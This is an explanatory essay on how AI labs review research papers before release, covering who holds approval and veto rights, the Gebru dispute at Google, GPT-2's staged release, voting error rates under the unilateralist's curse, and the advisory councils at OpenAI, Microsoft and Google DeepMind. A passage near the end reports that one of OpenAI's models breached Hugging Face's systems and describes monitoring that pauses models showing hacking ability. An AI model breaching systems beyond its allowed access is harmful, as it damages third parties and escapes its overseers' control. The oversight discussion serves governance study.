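# Who decides when an AI lab's paper is flagged: decision authority, escalation and appeal in publication review

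## What publication review in an AI lab is and who takes part

Publication review is a company's check of its researchers' papers, blog posts, datasets and code before they become public. Companies in many industries do something similar, but the stakes are unusual at an AI lab because one paper can contain a method that competitors would pay for, details that a criminal could use, and bad news about a product the company sells. Most papers go through without incident. A flagged paper is one that someone in the review has marked as needing more than routine approval, and somebody then has to decide whether it can be published.

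AI labs publish little about how they make that decision. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page briefly describes an internal group, the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC), that evaluates research and projects against the company's AI principles, but it gives no procedure for papers. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he had not always agreed with the company's stance on publication review, although he had helped write several versions of its policies and thought some limits on publishing in industry were reasonable. Outsiders know the rest mostly from leaked emails, press reports and former staff, and these sources tend to cover cases that ended in a dispute.

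### From draft to release

The most detailed account of how a paper ordinarily moves through review comes from one such dispute, at Google in late 2020. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains two internal emails, one by Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, and one by Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division. Gebru and Dean disagree about how Google treated one of her papers, which dealt with the risks of large language models, but together their emails describe most of the steps in the review process.

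Authors first circulate a draft, as Gebru did with more than 30 researchers. If the subject is delicate, they may also warn other departments early. Gebru told the public relations and policy staff before she wrote her paper, and by her account they only asked for updates over two months. The paper then enters internal review. Dean said Google required this review for everything its researchers submit outside the company, and required two weeks for it. An approver, usually a manager, clears the paper for a conference or journal. A team from several departments also reads it and can ask for changes or find it unsuitable for submission. The standard review looks for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets, according to current and former employees cited in Silicon UK's *Google Asked AI Researchers To Strike Positive Tone*. By the end of 2020, Google had added another round of review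 for "sensitive topics".

A paper can be flagged at any of these points, and Gebru's was flagged very late. Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits of having a seat at the table* reports that her team put the paper into review on October 7 and had approval a day later. The team then submitted it to a conference. The cross-departmental team finished reading it only after that, and Dean and another executive then decided that it fell short of Google's standard because it ignored relevant research. Gebru wrote that her manager's manager told her to retract it within about a week. She could hear the objections only if her manager read them to her from a confidential document, and she was not allowed to know who had written them.

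Dean partly blamed the authors for giving reviewers one day instead of two weeks. An employee group, Google Walkout for Real Change, responded with figures from the company's internal reviews showing that most took place right before the deadline and 41 percent after it, Vice reported. The group was campaigning against Google at the time, so its figures deserve some caution. If they are right, Google's researchers routinely broke its two-week rule, and a paper could be submitted to a conference before anyone at the company had reviewed it properly.

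In 2021 Maggie Johnson, chief operating officer of Google's research division, told staff that most papers would need no extra vetting under a new procedure, according to Fudzilla's *Google to change AI ethics procedures*.

### Participants and decision rights

A reviewer's decision right, meaning a defined power over a case, is more informative than the reviewer's job title. Reviewers may have the right to advise, approve, veto or overrule. A reviewer who advises gives an opinion that the decider may ignore, while one who approves gives the consent a paper needs before it can move on. A reviewer with a veto can stop a paper even if everyone else wants it published, and one who can overrule may replace a decision that somebody else has already made. Approval and veto overlap in practice. If a paper needs signatures from five departments, each department can block it by refusing to sign, so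 each has a veto even if the lab calls it approval.

The table lists the usual participants and the rights that fit their roles. Labs seldom publish who holds which rights, so the right-hand column is inferred from the few documented cases and from what each job involves.

| Participant | What they contribute | Likely decision right |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | The draft, and the best knowledge of what is in it | None over release; they can revise or withdraw |
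| Research leads and managers | A judgement of scientific quality | Approve |
| Policy and legal staff | Knowledge of regulation, contracts and trade secrets | Advise, or veto where the lab requires their signature |
| Communications staff | A view of how press and public will react | Advise, sometimes more |
| Security staff | Knowledge of misuse, attacks and leaks | Advise, or veto on hazard |
| Review council | Discussion of hard cases across departments | Advise or veto, depending on the lab |
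| Executives | Responsibility for the company as a whole | Overrule |

Google executives clearly had the right to overrule an approval in 2020, because they reversed one. It is much less clear what authority the other contributors had. Gebru asked for the names of everyone consulted and their exact feedback, and Dean listed that request among the conditions the company would not meet. Without the names, an author cannot tell whether a comment is a colleague's suggestion or an order. Google DeepMind describes the RSC as "advising and partnering with" research teams, which suggests an advisory role but does not specify whether the council can stop a paper.

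This kind of vagueness causes problems even when everyone acts in good faith. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that an exception for hazardous findings can become "a cover for selective opacity" unless the lab has settled who decides and by what criteria. As part of the remedy, it proposes printing the committee members' names in the publication itself, so that identifiable people are responsible for any restriction.

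### Grounds for holding a paper back

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase "information hazard" and defined it as a risk arising from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's categories, gives the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen as an example of a data hazard. An idea hazard arises from a general idea, even without such detail, and an attention hazard arises when someone points to a dangerous fact that is already known. A reviewer can remove a data hazard by cutting the sequence from a paper, but an idea hazard remains as long as the paper keeps its main claim. A clumsy public refusal may also create an attention hazard.

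Much of the difficult material is dual-use research, which can be used for both good and harm. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that generates text, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it listed writing assistants and better translation among the likely uses. It also listed fake news articles, impersonation and spam. All of these uses depend on the same ability, so no reviewer could have approved a release that allowed only the beneficial ones.

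OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model because of those harmful uses. This is an example of the hazard ground for withholding work, which is that its content could help someone cause serious harm. The commercial ground is that publication would help competitors or expose trade secrets. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A company can raise the same objection to an employee's paper. On the reputational ground, a company withholds or changes a paper because it would make the company or its products look bad. In 2020, for example, a senior Google manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a study on content recommendation, according to Silicon UK.

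One paper can raise all of these objections. A study of how to break a chatbot's safeguards may help attackers, reveal how the product works and embarrass the firm. A reviewer who cares mostly about the embarrassment has an incentive to cite the risk from attackers instead. Google's guidance to research staff did little to separate the grounds for objection, listing ethical, reputational, regulatory and legal issues in a single sentence.

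### What can happen to a flagged paper

A flag is only a request for a closer look, so the paper can always be released unchanged. If reviewers want changes, the mildest outcome is an edit to the wording or claims, though even this can do harm. Internal reviewers at Google had demanded changes to at least three AI papers to avoid casting the company's technology in a negative light, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Fudzilla. Redaction removes particular passages so that the rest can appear. An embargo delays the unaltered text for a fixed period, which suits a commercial secret that will soon lose its value or a software flaw that someone needs time to fix. Restricted sharing lets chosen outsiders, but not the public, see the work under conditions. Refusal keeps the whole paper inside the company.

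A lab can combine these outcomes and treat parts of one project differently. With GPT-2, OpenAI published a technical paper and a small version of the model but withheld the training data, training code and large version.

### From open publication to staged release

AI companies published freely for much of the 2010s, and the practice began earlier. In Google Research's *Can You Publish at Google?* (2008), an employee tried to dispel the belief that publishing there was hard: "It is easy to publish, easy to put code into open source". OpenAI went further at its founding in 2015, when its purpose included making its findings public and royalty-free, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*.

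OpenAI qualified that promise in its 2018 Charter. It wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. OpenAI cited only safety and security as reasons for publishing less and did not mention competitors. The clause is more a forecast than a rule, because OpenAI did not specify who would judge a given paper or how.

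GPT-2 was the first prominent test of publication review. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the model in four sizes over nine months. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), came out in February 2019. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, came last. Meanwhile, four research organisations studied the larger models under a non-commercial legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both. Cornell University, for instance, examined how readily people believe machine-written disinformation. With the May release, OpenAI published some of the factors it had weighed, including how soon others could replicate the model and what experts thought, but it did not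 name the people who weighed them.

Observers have never agreed on whether the caution made sense. The digital-rights group EFF objected at the time that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. Solaiman and colleagues found minimal evidence of misuse by the end of the nine-month delay, but conceded that motivated groups could by then replicate the model whatever OpenAI did. Minimal evidence of misuse would be expected whether the delay had worked or the model had never been very dangerous. Sam Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the worry "misplaced" in retrospect, but credited it with leading OpenAI to its strategy of releasing systems step by step. His principles contain no clause on publishing research. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reported that Brundage had objected to an earlier OpenAI account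 of the episode.

Industry's share of the public literature has shrunk since then. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) tracks five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and finds that the proportion of papers with an industry author fell notably after peaking between 2018 and 2021. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports some evidence that public AI research declined broadly between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Neither study measured publication review, and companies may also publish less because they have moved researchers onto products. Still, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has named commercial pressure as a cause of secrecy. Reed Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, quotes him calling the loss of openness "a shame" but "understandable". Google DeepMind, Meta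 and OpenAI had all tightened their control over publication in 2025, before that interview.

### Why the decision starts with the employer

The law gives a researcher little power to contest a company's refusal to publish. Under US copyright law, a paper that an employee writes as part of the job is a "work made for hire". According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Made for Hire*, the employer counts as the paper's author and owns the copyright unless the two have signed an agreement that says otherwise. Whether a text is part of the job depends on factors such as the writer's usual tasks, when they wrote it and whose equipment they used, so an essay written at home on a Sunday might well belong to the researcher.

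Owning the copyright in an essay would not settle who may disclose its ideas, because copyright protects only the wording. Confidentiality duties cover the ideas. In its Code of Conduct, Google tells employees to protect trade secrets and to consult company policy before any external communication or disclosure. Anyone who wants to give a talk on the company's behalf must first ask a manager and the communications department, and employees can be fired for breaking the Code. Google does allow staff to report violations of law to a government agency, but scientific papers are rarely reports of that kind.

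The author needs the company's permission to publish, and the company can withhold a paper without proving that it is dangerous. Google has said publicly that its scientists have "substantial" freedom (Insurance Journal, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'*, 2020), but that freedom comes from company policy, and the company can narrow it.

In a few fields the government can block publication even when the employer would allow it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites two American examples: the Atomic Energy Act, which makes nuclear weapons design information classified by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government forbid publication of patent applications with national security implications. Neither law helps an author publish work that the employer has refused to release.

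## Choosing who makes the final decision

A company that can withhold any of its researchers' papers must choose who makes the final decision on a flagged paper. It could be the authors, their research lead, policy and legal staff, a standing council, an executive or an outside body. They know different things about a paper and have different stakes in its release, so they tend to make different mistakes.

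Most entries in this table are inferences from what each role involves.

| Decider | Knows best | Stake in release | Speed | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | The method, including what the draft leaves out | Credit and career; most of any harm falls on others | Immediate | Releasing too readily |
| Research leads | Scientific quality and rival work | A share of the team's credit or embarrassment | A day or so | Going easy on their own team |
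| Policy or legal staff | Law, contracts and regulators | Blame for a bad release, little credit for a good one | Days to weeks | Holding back too much |
| Standing council | Several fields, and its own earlier cases | Small, though members work for the company | Weeks, unless it can meet at short notice | Following its most senior member |
| Executives | The company's plans and other risks | Revenue, reputation and legal exposure | Fast, but with little time to read | Favouring the company's interest |
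| Outside body | The hazard, and what is already public | None in the product; its own reputation | Slowest, since it first needs access | Missing context, or excess caution |

Authors understand their work better than anyone else. A researcher who has spent a year on a new cyberattack knows which step is hard to reproduce, and anyone else making the decision would have to ask. But that researcher also has a personal reason to publish, because the paper will help them get their next job, and they don't know the people the attack would harm. Even a conscientious author may know nothing about how criminals work.

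Research leads can decide quickly because they mostly check whether the science is good. In Timnit Gebru's case at Google, approval took a day. A scientific check is enough for a paper that nobody considers dangerous, and sending such a paper to a council would delay it by weeks for no benefit. A dispute about misuse needs more than that, because a lead may be no better placed than the author to judge it.

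Policy and legal staff have the opposite incentive, which is to hold papers back. A lawyer who approves a paper that later helps a criminal will have to explain that approval, but nobody will ask the lawyer to account for a useful paper that never appeared. Policy and legal staff should decide whether release would break a law or a contract, but on other questions they are better suited to advising than to making the final decision.

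Executives can weigh all the considerations together and enforce the decision. They can also refuse to release something the company wants to sell. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on safety. But an executive's caution about products is weak evidence of fairness towards papers, because the company loses sales when it shelves a model, whereas it loses almost nothing when it shelves an awkward paper and may avoid bad press.

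An outside body has no product to protect, but the company must first show it the paper, which exposes any trade secret or dangerous method in it to more people. Perhaps for that reason, outsiders usually advise rather than decide. In late 2025, for example, OpenAI planned an advisory group called the Frontier Risk Council to bring in experienced cyber defenders (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*).

That leaves the standing council, which can combine several kinds of knowledge. How well it does so depends heavily on how many members must agree before the lab publishes a paper.

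### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose a team working on an HIV vaccine accidentally creates an airborne form of the virus. Most of the team think publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon everyone knows. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg use this imaginary case in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) to introduce a problem that arises even when everybody means well. If any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member effectively decides for all of them. The larger the group, the more likely somebody's optimism is badly mistaken. They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

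In their model, a paper has a true net value to the world, *V*, which is negative if publishing would do more harm than good. Nobody knows *V*, so each judge relies on an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error, and approves the paper if the estimate is above zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, a judge wrongly approves a harmful paper with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). If *N* judges err independently and any one of them may release the paper, a harmful paper is released with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

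If a paper's true value is half a standard deviation below zero, a single judge approves it only when the judge's error in its favour is larger than that. With normally distributed errors that average zero, this happens 31% of the time. If any one of five independent judges may release the paper, it stays unpublished only when all five refuse. The chance of that is 0.69 to the fifth power, or 16%, so the paper is published 84% of the time. If a majority decides, at least three judges must wrongly approve it, which happens about 17% of the time.

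The curse works in reverse when any one judge can block a paper. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. The lab ought to publish a paper that is half a standard deviation above zero, but each judge wrongly rejects such a paper 31% of the time. If all five judges must approve it, at least one blocks it 84% of the time.

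| Who can release the paper | Harmful paper released | Beneficial paper blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 31% | 31% |
| Any one of five | 84% | 0.3% |
| A majority of five | 17% | 17% |
| All five together, so each has a veto | 0.3% | 84% |

The five reviewers in the last row have the same judgement as those in the other rows, and they need not be timid or hostile to openness. A lab can end up requiring five reviewers by adding a signature after each scare. Google DeepMind reportedly requires several sign-offs for some papers, which carries this risk.

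The effect extends beyond borderline papers. For a paper one standard deviation below zero, a single judge wrongly approves 16% of the time, and a majority of five does so about 3% of the time. But if there are four judges and any one of them can release the paper, it gets out about half the time.

A majority vote looks best in the table partly because the table treats both mistakes as equally bad. Wrongly publishing a paper is often worse than wrongly withholding it, because a lab can publish a withheld paper later but can't take a published method back from everyone who has copied it. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is worse when an action is irreversible. For a paper that might help someone make a biological weapon, a lab could reasonably give every qualified reviewer a veto and accept that it will lose many good papers. That rule makes little sense for a paper whose worst effect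 would be bad press.

### Ways to lift the curse

Judges can start by pooling what they know. If the five judges averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would wrongly release the harmful paper about 13% of the time, slightly less often than under a majority vote. But discussion does not always lead to agreement, and each additional person who learns the details of a hazardous paper in order to judge it might leak them.

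Judges who cannot confer can each set a higher threshold for acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this threshold for a case in which the true values of proposals are centered on zero and vary as much as the judges' errors. If either of two people can act alone, each should act only when the apparent value is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who is one of four with a veto should use it only on papers that look clearly bad, and should write down milder doubts as advice.

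Giving the decision to one person also removes the group's bias. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule that the tallest member decides. In their simulations, this rule does nearly as well as carefully adjusting everyone's bar, because the number of people who could act no longer matters. But nobody corrects the single decider's mistakes, so a lab that uses one has the 31% error rate in both directions if that person is unbiased, and does worse if not.

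Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that history seems full of people who did good by defying their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government study of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that the vote might have gone Ellsberg's way if it had included people outside the government. The second reply is a problem for AI labs, where everyone who votes on a paper normally works for the company it might embarrass. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that deferring to the group makes matters worse when the group is already too reluctant to act.

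A well-designed vote controls only one lab's decision. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if national laws settle a question, the unilateralist's curse can return among nations, because the most permissive one decides for the rest. Labs are in a similar position. If five labs independently discover the same harmful method, and each uses a majority vote that wrongly approves publication 17% of the time, the chance that at least one of them publishes is about 62%.

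### When reviewers share their mistakes

All these figures depend on judges making errors independently of one another. Reviewers at the same company are unlikely to do so, because they may read the same summary and hear the research director's opinion before giving their own.

Suppose half of the variance in each judge's error comes from a source that all five share. The curse weakens, and any-one-may-release lets the harmful paper out about 65% of the time instead of 84%. Majority vote gets worse, letting it out about 27% of the time instead of 17%, which is only slightly better than the 31% for one judge alone. If the errors are identical, every rule in the table gives 31%, so five reviews are no more accurate than one.

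Shared bias does more damage than shared noise. If all five reviewers underrate a beneficial paper by one standard deviation because it makes the company look bad, and their remaining errors are independent, a paper half a standard deviation above zero will look, on average, half a standard deviation below it. One such reviewer would block it 69% of the time, and a majority of five would block it 83% of the time. Voting averages out the random errors but not the bias, so the group is wrong more often than a single reviewer. Bostrom and colleagues therefore recommend voting as a cure for bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent.

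A lab can get some of that independence with little effort by asking reviewers to write down a verdict before they see anyone else's. Choosing reviewers from different departments should also help, although people who depend on the same executive for promotion may still favor the same verdict.

### Advisory and binding bodies

A binding body's decision takes effect unless someone with the right to overrule it does so, while an advisory body can vote on a recommendation but has no power to stop anything. Two well-documented bodies, at Microsoft and OpenAI, are both mainly advisory. They deal with products and models instead of papers, but the companies have described these bodies' powers in more detail than any lab has described its publication review.

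Eric Horvitz, who then ran Microsoft's research division, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded Microsoft's AETHER Committee (AI and ethics in engineering and research) in 2016. According to *Aether Committee*, on Horvitz's website, a working group examined "sensitive uses" of AI, such as products that could injure people or affect their access to credit or housing. It took difficult cases to the full committee. When questions remained, the committee went to the company's senior leaders, often with several options and an assessment of each one's drawbacks. Microsoft's leadership team makes the final decision on the most sensitive and novel matters.

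AETHER's reviews led Microsoft to turn down some customer projects and limit others, according to Horvitz's website. But ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* describes a committee that could neither make nor enforce policy, and whose limitations soon became clear. In 2019 Microsoft set up an Office of Responsible AI, which took over reviewing sensitive uses and administering the company's rules. Microsoft kept AETHER as an adviser to senior leadership. The company had found that good advice was not enough without staff responsible for making sure product teams followed it.

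OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) consists of internal safety leaders from several parts of the company. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews how dangerous a new model's abilities are and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

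Leaders can even decide without the group. OpenAI states that the SAG cannot "filibuster", meaning that it cannot block a release by continuing to deliberate. Leaders also appoint its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board of directors can reverse leaders' decisions, and a board committee can demand information. The board may therefore overrule an executive who ignores the SAG, but only if it looks into the case and disagrees.

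The SAG's one binding power is to make the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a particular model. A lab could give an advisory council a similar power over papers by letting it decide which ones it must see. Executives could still reject the council's advice, but they could not keep an awkward paper from it by calling the paper routine. For this to work, the lab would have to omit the clause that lets leaders decide without the SAG.

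The other source of influence is a written record. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees request a summary of its recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. For major releases, it also promises to publish the reasoning behind the decision. But its rules on decision-making don't require leaders to explain in writing why they departed from the group's advice. In publication review, such a requirement would add little work, since the executive would only have to write a paragraph, and it would give the author specific reasons to respond to.

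This arrangement was still in use in 2026, though it may not last. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, refers readers to the same appendix for details of how the company governs releases. In August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. One of its models had breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and its upcoming model Astra had shown signs of critical hacking ability. *Path to Astra*, published in September, still justified Astra's release under the existing framework.

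Outsiders have not always been able to tell from written rules who made a decision. OpenAI slowed Astra's development in August 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* noted that the company had not said who decided this. The framework suggests it was the chief executive or a delegate, but that is only an inference.

The case for a purely advisory council is weaker for papers than for products. Leaders responsible for a company's survival can reasonably claim the right to decide on a launch worth billions of dollars, and a council that stalled one could do real harm, but few papers are that urgent. The lab could make the council's refusal binding when the dispute is about danger to the public, and still let executives settle purely commercial questions, where a mistake would mostly hurt the company.

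### Deadlock, silence and absence

Reviewers will sometimes split evenly, fail to answer, or be on holiday when a conference deadline falls. Unless the lab has decided in advance how to handle these cases, the most persistent person determines the outcome.

OpenAI and Microsoft both settle disagreements by naming someone to make the final decision. At OpenAI, the SAG's chair makes any final decision the group needs, but if leadership disagrees with the group, leadership decides. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* says that a hard case can go to AETHER and then to the senior leaders. However, both methods give the most senior person's view the most weight in the cases where knowledgeable people disagree.

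A missing reviewer can make a panel's decisions less reliable. If one member of the five-member majority panel described earlier is away, the other four will split two against two on the harmful paper about 27% of the time. If a tie means release, the panel wrongly publishes that paper 36% of the time. If a tie means the paper waits, that figure falls to 9%, but the panel wrongly blocks the equally beneficial paper 36% of the time. With all five present, both error rates were 17%. A lab can avoid the problem by appointing a deputy for each member, or let the chair break ties and accept that the chair will decide about a quarter of such cases alone.

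A reviewer's silence is harder to interpret, because it can mean anything from agreement to an unread email. If the lab treats silence as refusal, a busy reviewer can block a paper without giving a reason or even forming an opinion. Every required reviewer then has a veto, and some will wrongly refuse papers. If the lab treats silence as approval, an overloaded reviewer approves papers unread, including dangerous ones. The employee group that defended Gebru reported that 41% of Google's internal reviews finished after the deadline. If that figure is right, either rule would have decided many papers by default.

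OpenAI has adopted an explicit default for a different kind of emergency. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that a monitoring system pages staff when an AI model in training or testing seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule is sensible because a pause can be lifted, while a security breach may not be reversible, and because the short deadline prevents anyone from stalling indefinitely.

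A paper with a serious hazard flag resembles that case and should stay unpublished if no one responds. Most other papers don't, and if the only open question is wording or tone, the lab can allow publication once a fixed period has passed without an objection, which makes the reviewer responsible for objecting in time. Hazardous papers also need a deadline like the 30-minute limit, but a longer one. When a reviewer misses the deadline, the case should pass automatically to a named person with their own deadline, so that someone specific is always responsible for a paper on hold. If that person is also away, a deputy should have full power to decide, including the power to approve publication, because a deputy who can only extend the hold would delay the author without giving a decision.

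## Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council

Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) is the best-known standing council at an AI lab. The company has described it publicly many times, usually in a sentence or two. These descriptions explain what the council examines much more clearly than what happens when it objects.

### From the Institutional Review Committee to the RSC

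The first detailed description of the council uses an older name, the Institutional Review Committee (IRC). In *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release*, Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) wrote that the committee met every two weeks to evaluate DeepMind's "projects, papers, and collaborations". Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security experts and policy staff. They regularly recommended that teams change or slow down work, and identified projects that needed more outside advice.

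Meeting every two weeks, the committee would hear about 130 cases a year if it took five each time, and these would include projects and collaborations as well as papers. Somebody therefore had to choose which papers it saw, and DeepMind did not explain who did so or how. Rotation brings in members with fresh knowledge who don't remember earlier cases, so the committee could treat similar papers alike only if it kept good records.

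By October 2023 the company was using the name RSC. Google DeepMind wrote in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), a letter to the British government, that the council had held regular review meetings for more than five years. That dates the RSC to 2018 or earlier, so the company apparently regards the IRC and the RSC as the same body.

The letter, however, describes the members differently, as "a rotating set of Google DeepMind senior leaders" chosen to represent different teams and functions. These may be much the same people as the experts of 2022, since a senior leader can also be an ethicist or a security specialist. But if seniority has become the main qualification, the council has gained authority inside the company and probably lost some independence from it, because senior leaders are responsible for products and budgets.

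Google DeepMind now writes on its website that the RSC evaluates "research, projects and collaborations". Research presumably includes papers, but only the 2022 account mentions them explicitly.

The website also names Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, as co-chairs. Ibrahim can make sure teams act on the council's advice, but she also helps run the company that a paper might embarrass, and a junior member may hesitate to contradict her.

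The council's standard has changed as well. The IRC worked from DeepMind's own Operating Principles, which included a commitment to "sharing knowledge responsibly", while the RSC applies Google's AI Principles. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes the core of those principles as pursuing AI efforts whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". Google wrote that test for AI projects and has not explained how it would apply to a paper.

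Taken literally, the word "substantially" would make a large difference. Reviewers in the earlier voting model approved any paper that seemed to do more good than harm. A reviewer who instead required an apparent value at least half a standard deviation above zero would wrongly approve the model's harmful paper 16% of the time instead of 31%, but would wrongly reject the paper that is as beneficial as that one is harmful 50% of the time. That trade-off may be reasonable for a paper about a possible weapon, but it would be a poor one for most other papers.

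### How the committee handled AlphaFold 2

DeepMind's fullest account of a single case concerns AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues say the review began in 2020, during preparations for CASP, an assessment held every two years in which entrants predict protein structures that experimenters have only recently discovered. Before the assessment, while there was still time to change the plan, DeepMind's staff realised that AlphaFold might do very well and asked how it could speed up biology, what unintended consequences it might have and how the company could share it responsibly.

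Because many of these questions fell outside its expertise, DeepMind consulted more than 30 external specialists in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields.

DeepMind was cautious at first because it worried about both accidents and deliberate harm. Discussions with specialists persuaded the company that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, because many practical barriers would remain. Many of the specialists also argued strongly that free and widespread access would do the most good. DeepMind's conclusion about harm applied only to AlphaFold, and the company accepted that it would have to evaluate future advances carefully.

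DeepMind had considered leaving out predictions in which AlphaFold had little confidence, but changed its plan after the specialists argued for keeping them and labelling them clearly. The specialists also advised the company on how to present the uncertainty, so that biologists can see which parts of a structure to trust and where to use another method. Wrong structures could have misled researchers, but leaving out all the low-confidence predictions would have made the release less useful.

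The specialists also worried that AlphaFold would mostly help fields that were already well funded. They encouraged DeepMind to directly support researchers studying neglected tropical diseases, which mainly affect poorer parts of the world.

The IRC then endorsed a set of releases:

- two papers in *Nature* with open source code, followed soon afterwards by an online tool for people who did not want to run the code themselves
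- a free database, built with the European Bioinformatics Institute, that at first covered every protein in the human body and later grew to more than 200 million structures
- three-dimensional displays in the database that mark high-confidence and low-confidence regions
- partnerships with groups working on neglected diseases and plastic-eating enzymes.

Because the committee was evidently considering much more than whether to publish a paper, it could match each form of release to a different need. DeepMind also promised to take more outside advice at every stage of later reviews. Similarly, for AlphaFold 3, a council of senior internal experts gave "further feedback" on an assessment made with outside specialists, according to Google.

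The case is weaker evidence about decision rights. The company wrote the account itself, two years later, about one of its greatest successes. "Endorsed" might mean that the committee gave approval the team needed, or that it supported a plan executives had already chosen. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues do not report a vote or a dissenting member, or explain what would have happened if the committee had refused. AlphaFold also brought DeepMind much credit, so its review did not test how the committee would treat a paper that made the company look bad.

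### Which bodies handle papers and which handle models

Most of what the company has published about the RSC concerns AI models. According to its 2023 letter, a Responsible Development and Innovation team first works with researchers to find out whether a proposed model poses ethical or safety risks. If it might, the two teams write an Ethics and Safety Assessment, which sets out the risks and benefits, how they might arise and what the developers plan to do about them. They update the assessment as the model develops. The RSC reads it along with test results, then recommends whether the work should go ahead and on what conditions.

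This advice can lead to new work. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) reports that internal reviews of early models combining text with images or video revealed a need for better ways to measure discriminatory bias, so researchers adopted existing tests and developed new ones. The company also credits the RSC with sometimes prompting new safeguards, such as SynthID, its tool for watermarking AI-generated content. A council that sees a project early can influence it in this way without a veto. It has less scope to influence a finished paper, because the work is already done.

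The AGI Safety Council is a separate group led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the council analyses the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with the full range of human mental abilities, and recommends safety measures. It works closely with the RSC, and the company describes its task as protecting Google DeepMind's "processes, systems and research" from extreme risks. A paper on how an AI might evade human control could therefore concern both councils. The company has not explained which would lead the review, or what would happen if they disagreed.

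Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes two more bodies. The Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind "approves model releases". The AGI Futures Council consists of senior Google managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It gives the board and management its views on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI.

| Body | Known members | Subject | Stated power | Role in papers |
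|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRC (2022) | Rotating experts | Projects, papers and collaborations | Evaluates, endorses | Explicit |
| RSC | Rotating senior leaders; Ibrahim and King co-chair | Research, projects and collaborations | Evaluates, advises, recommends | Likely, as part of "research" |
| AGI Safety Council | Legg leads it | Extreme risks from AGI | Recommends | Possible, as part of "research" |
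| Launch Review forum | Not public | Model releases | Approves | None stated |
| AGI Futures Council | Google managers and Alphabet directors | Long-term effects of AGI | Recommends | None stated |

Google left the RSC out of its 2026 description of these governance forums, although two months earlier *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) had described the council as active. Perhaps the RSC now advises the Launch Review forum, which makes the decision. That would fit the company's other recent statements, but Google has not confirmed it.

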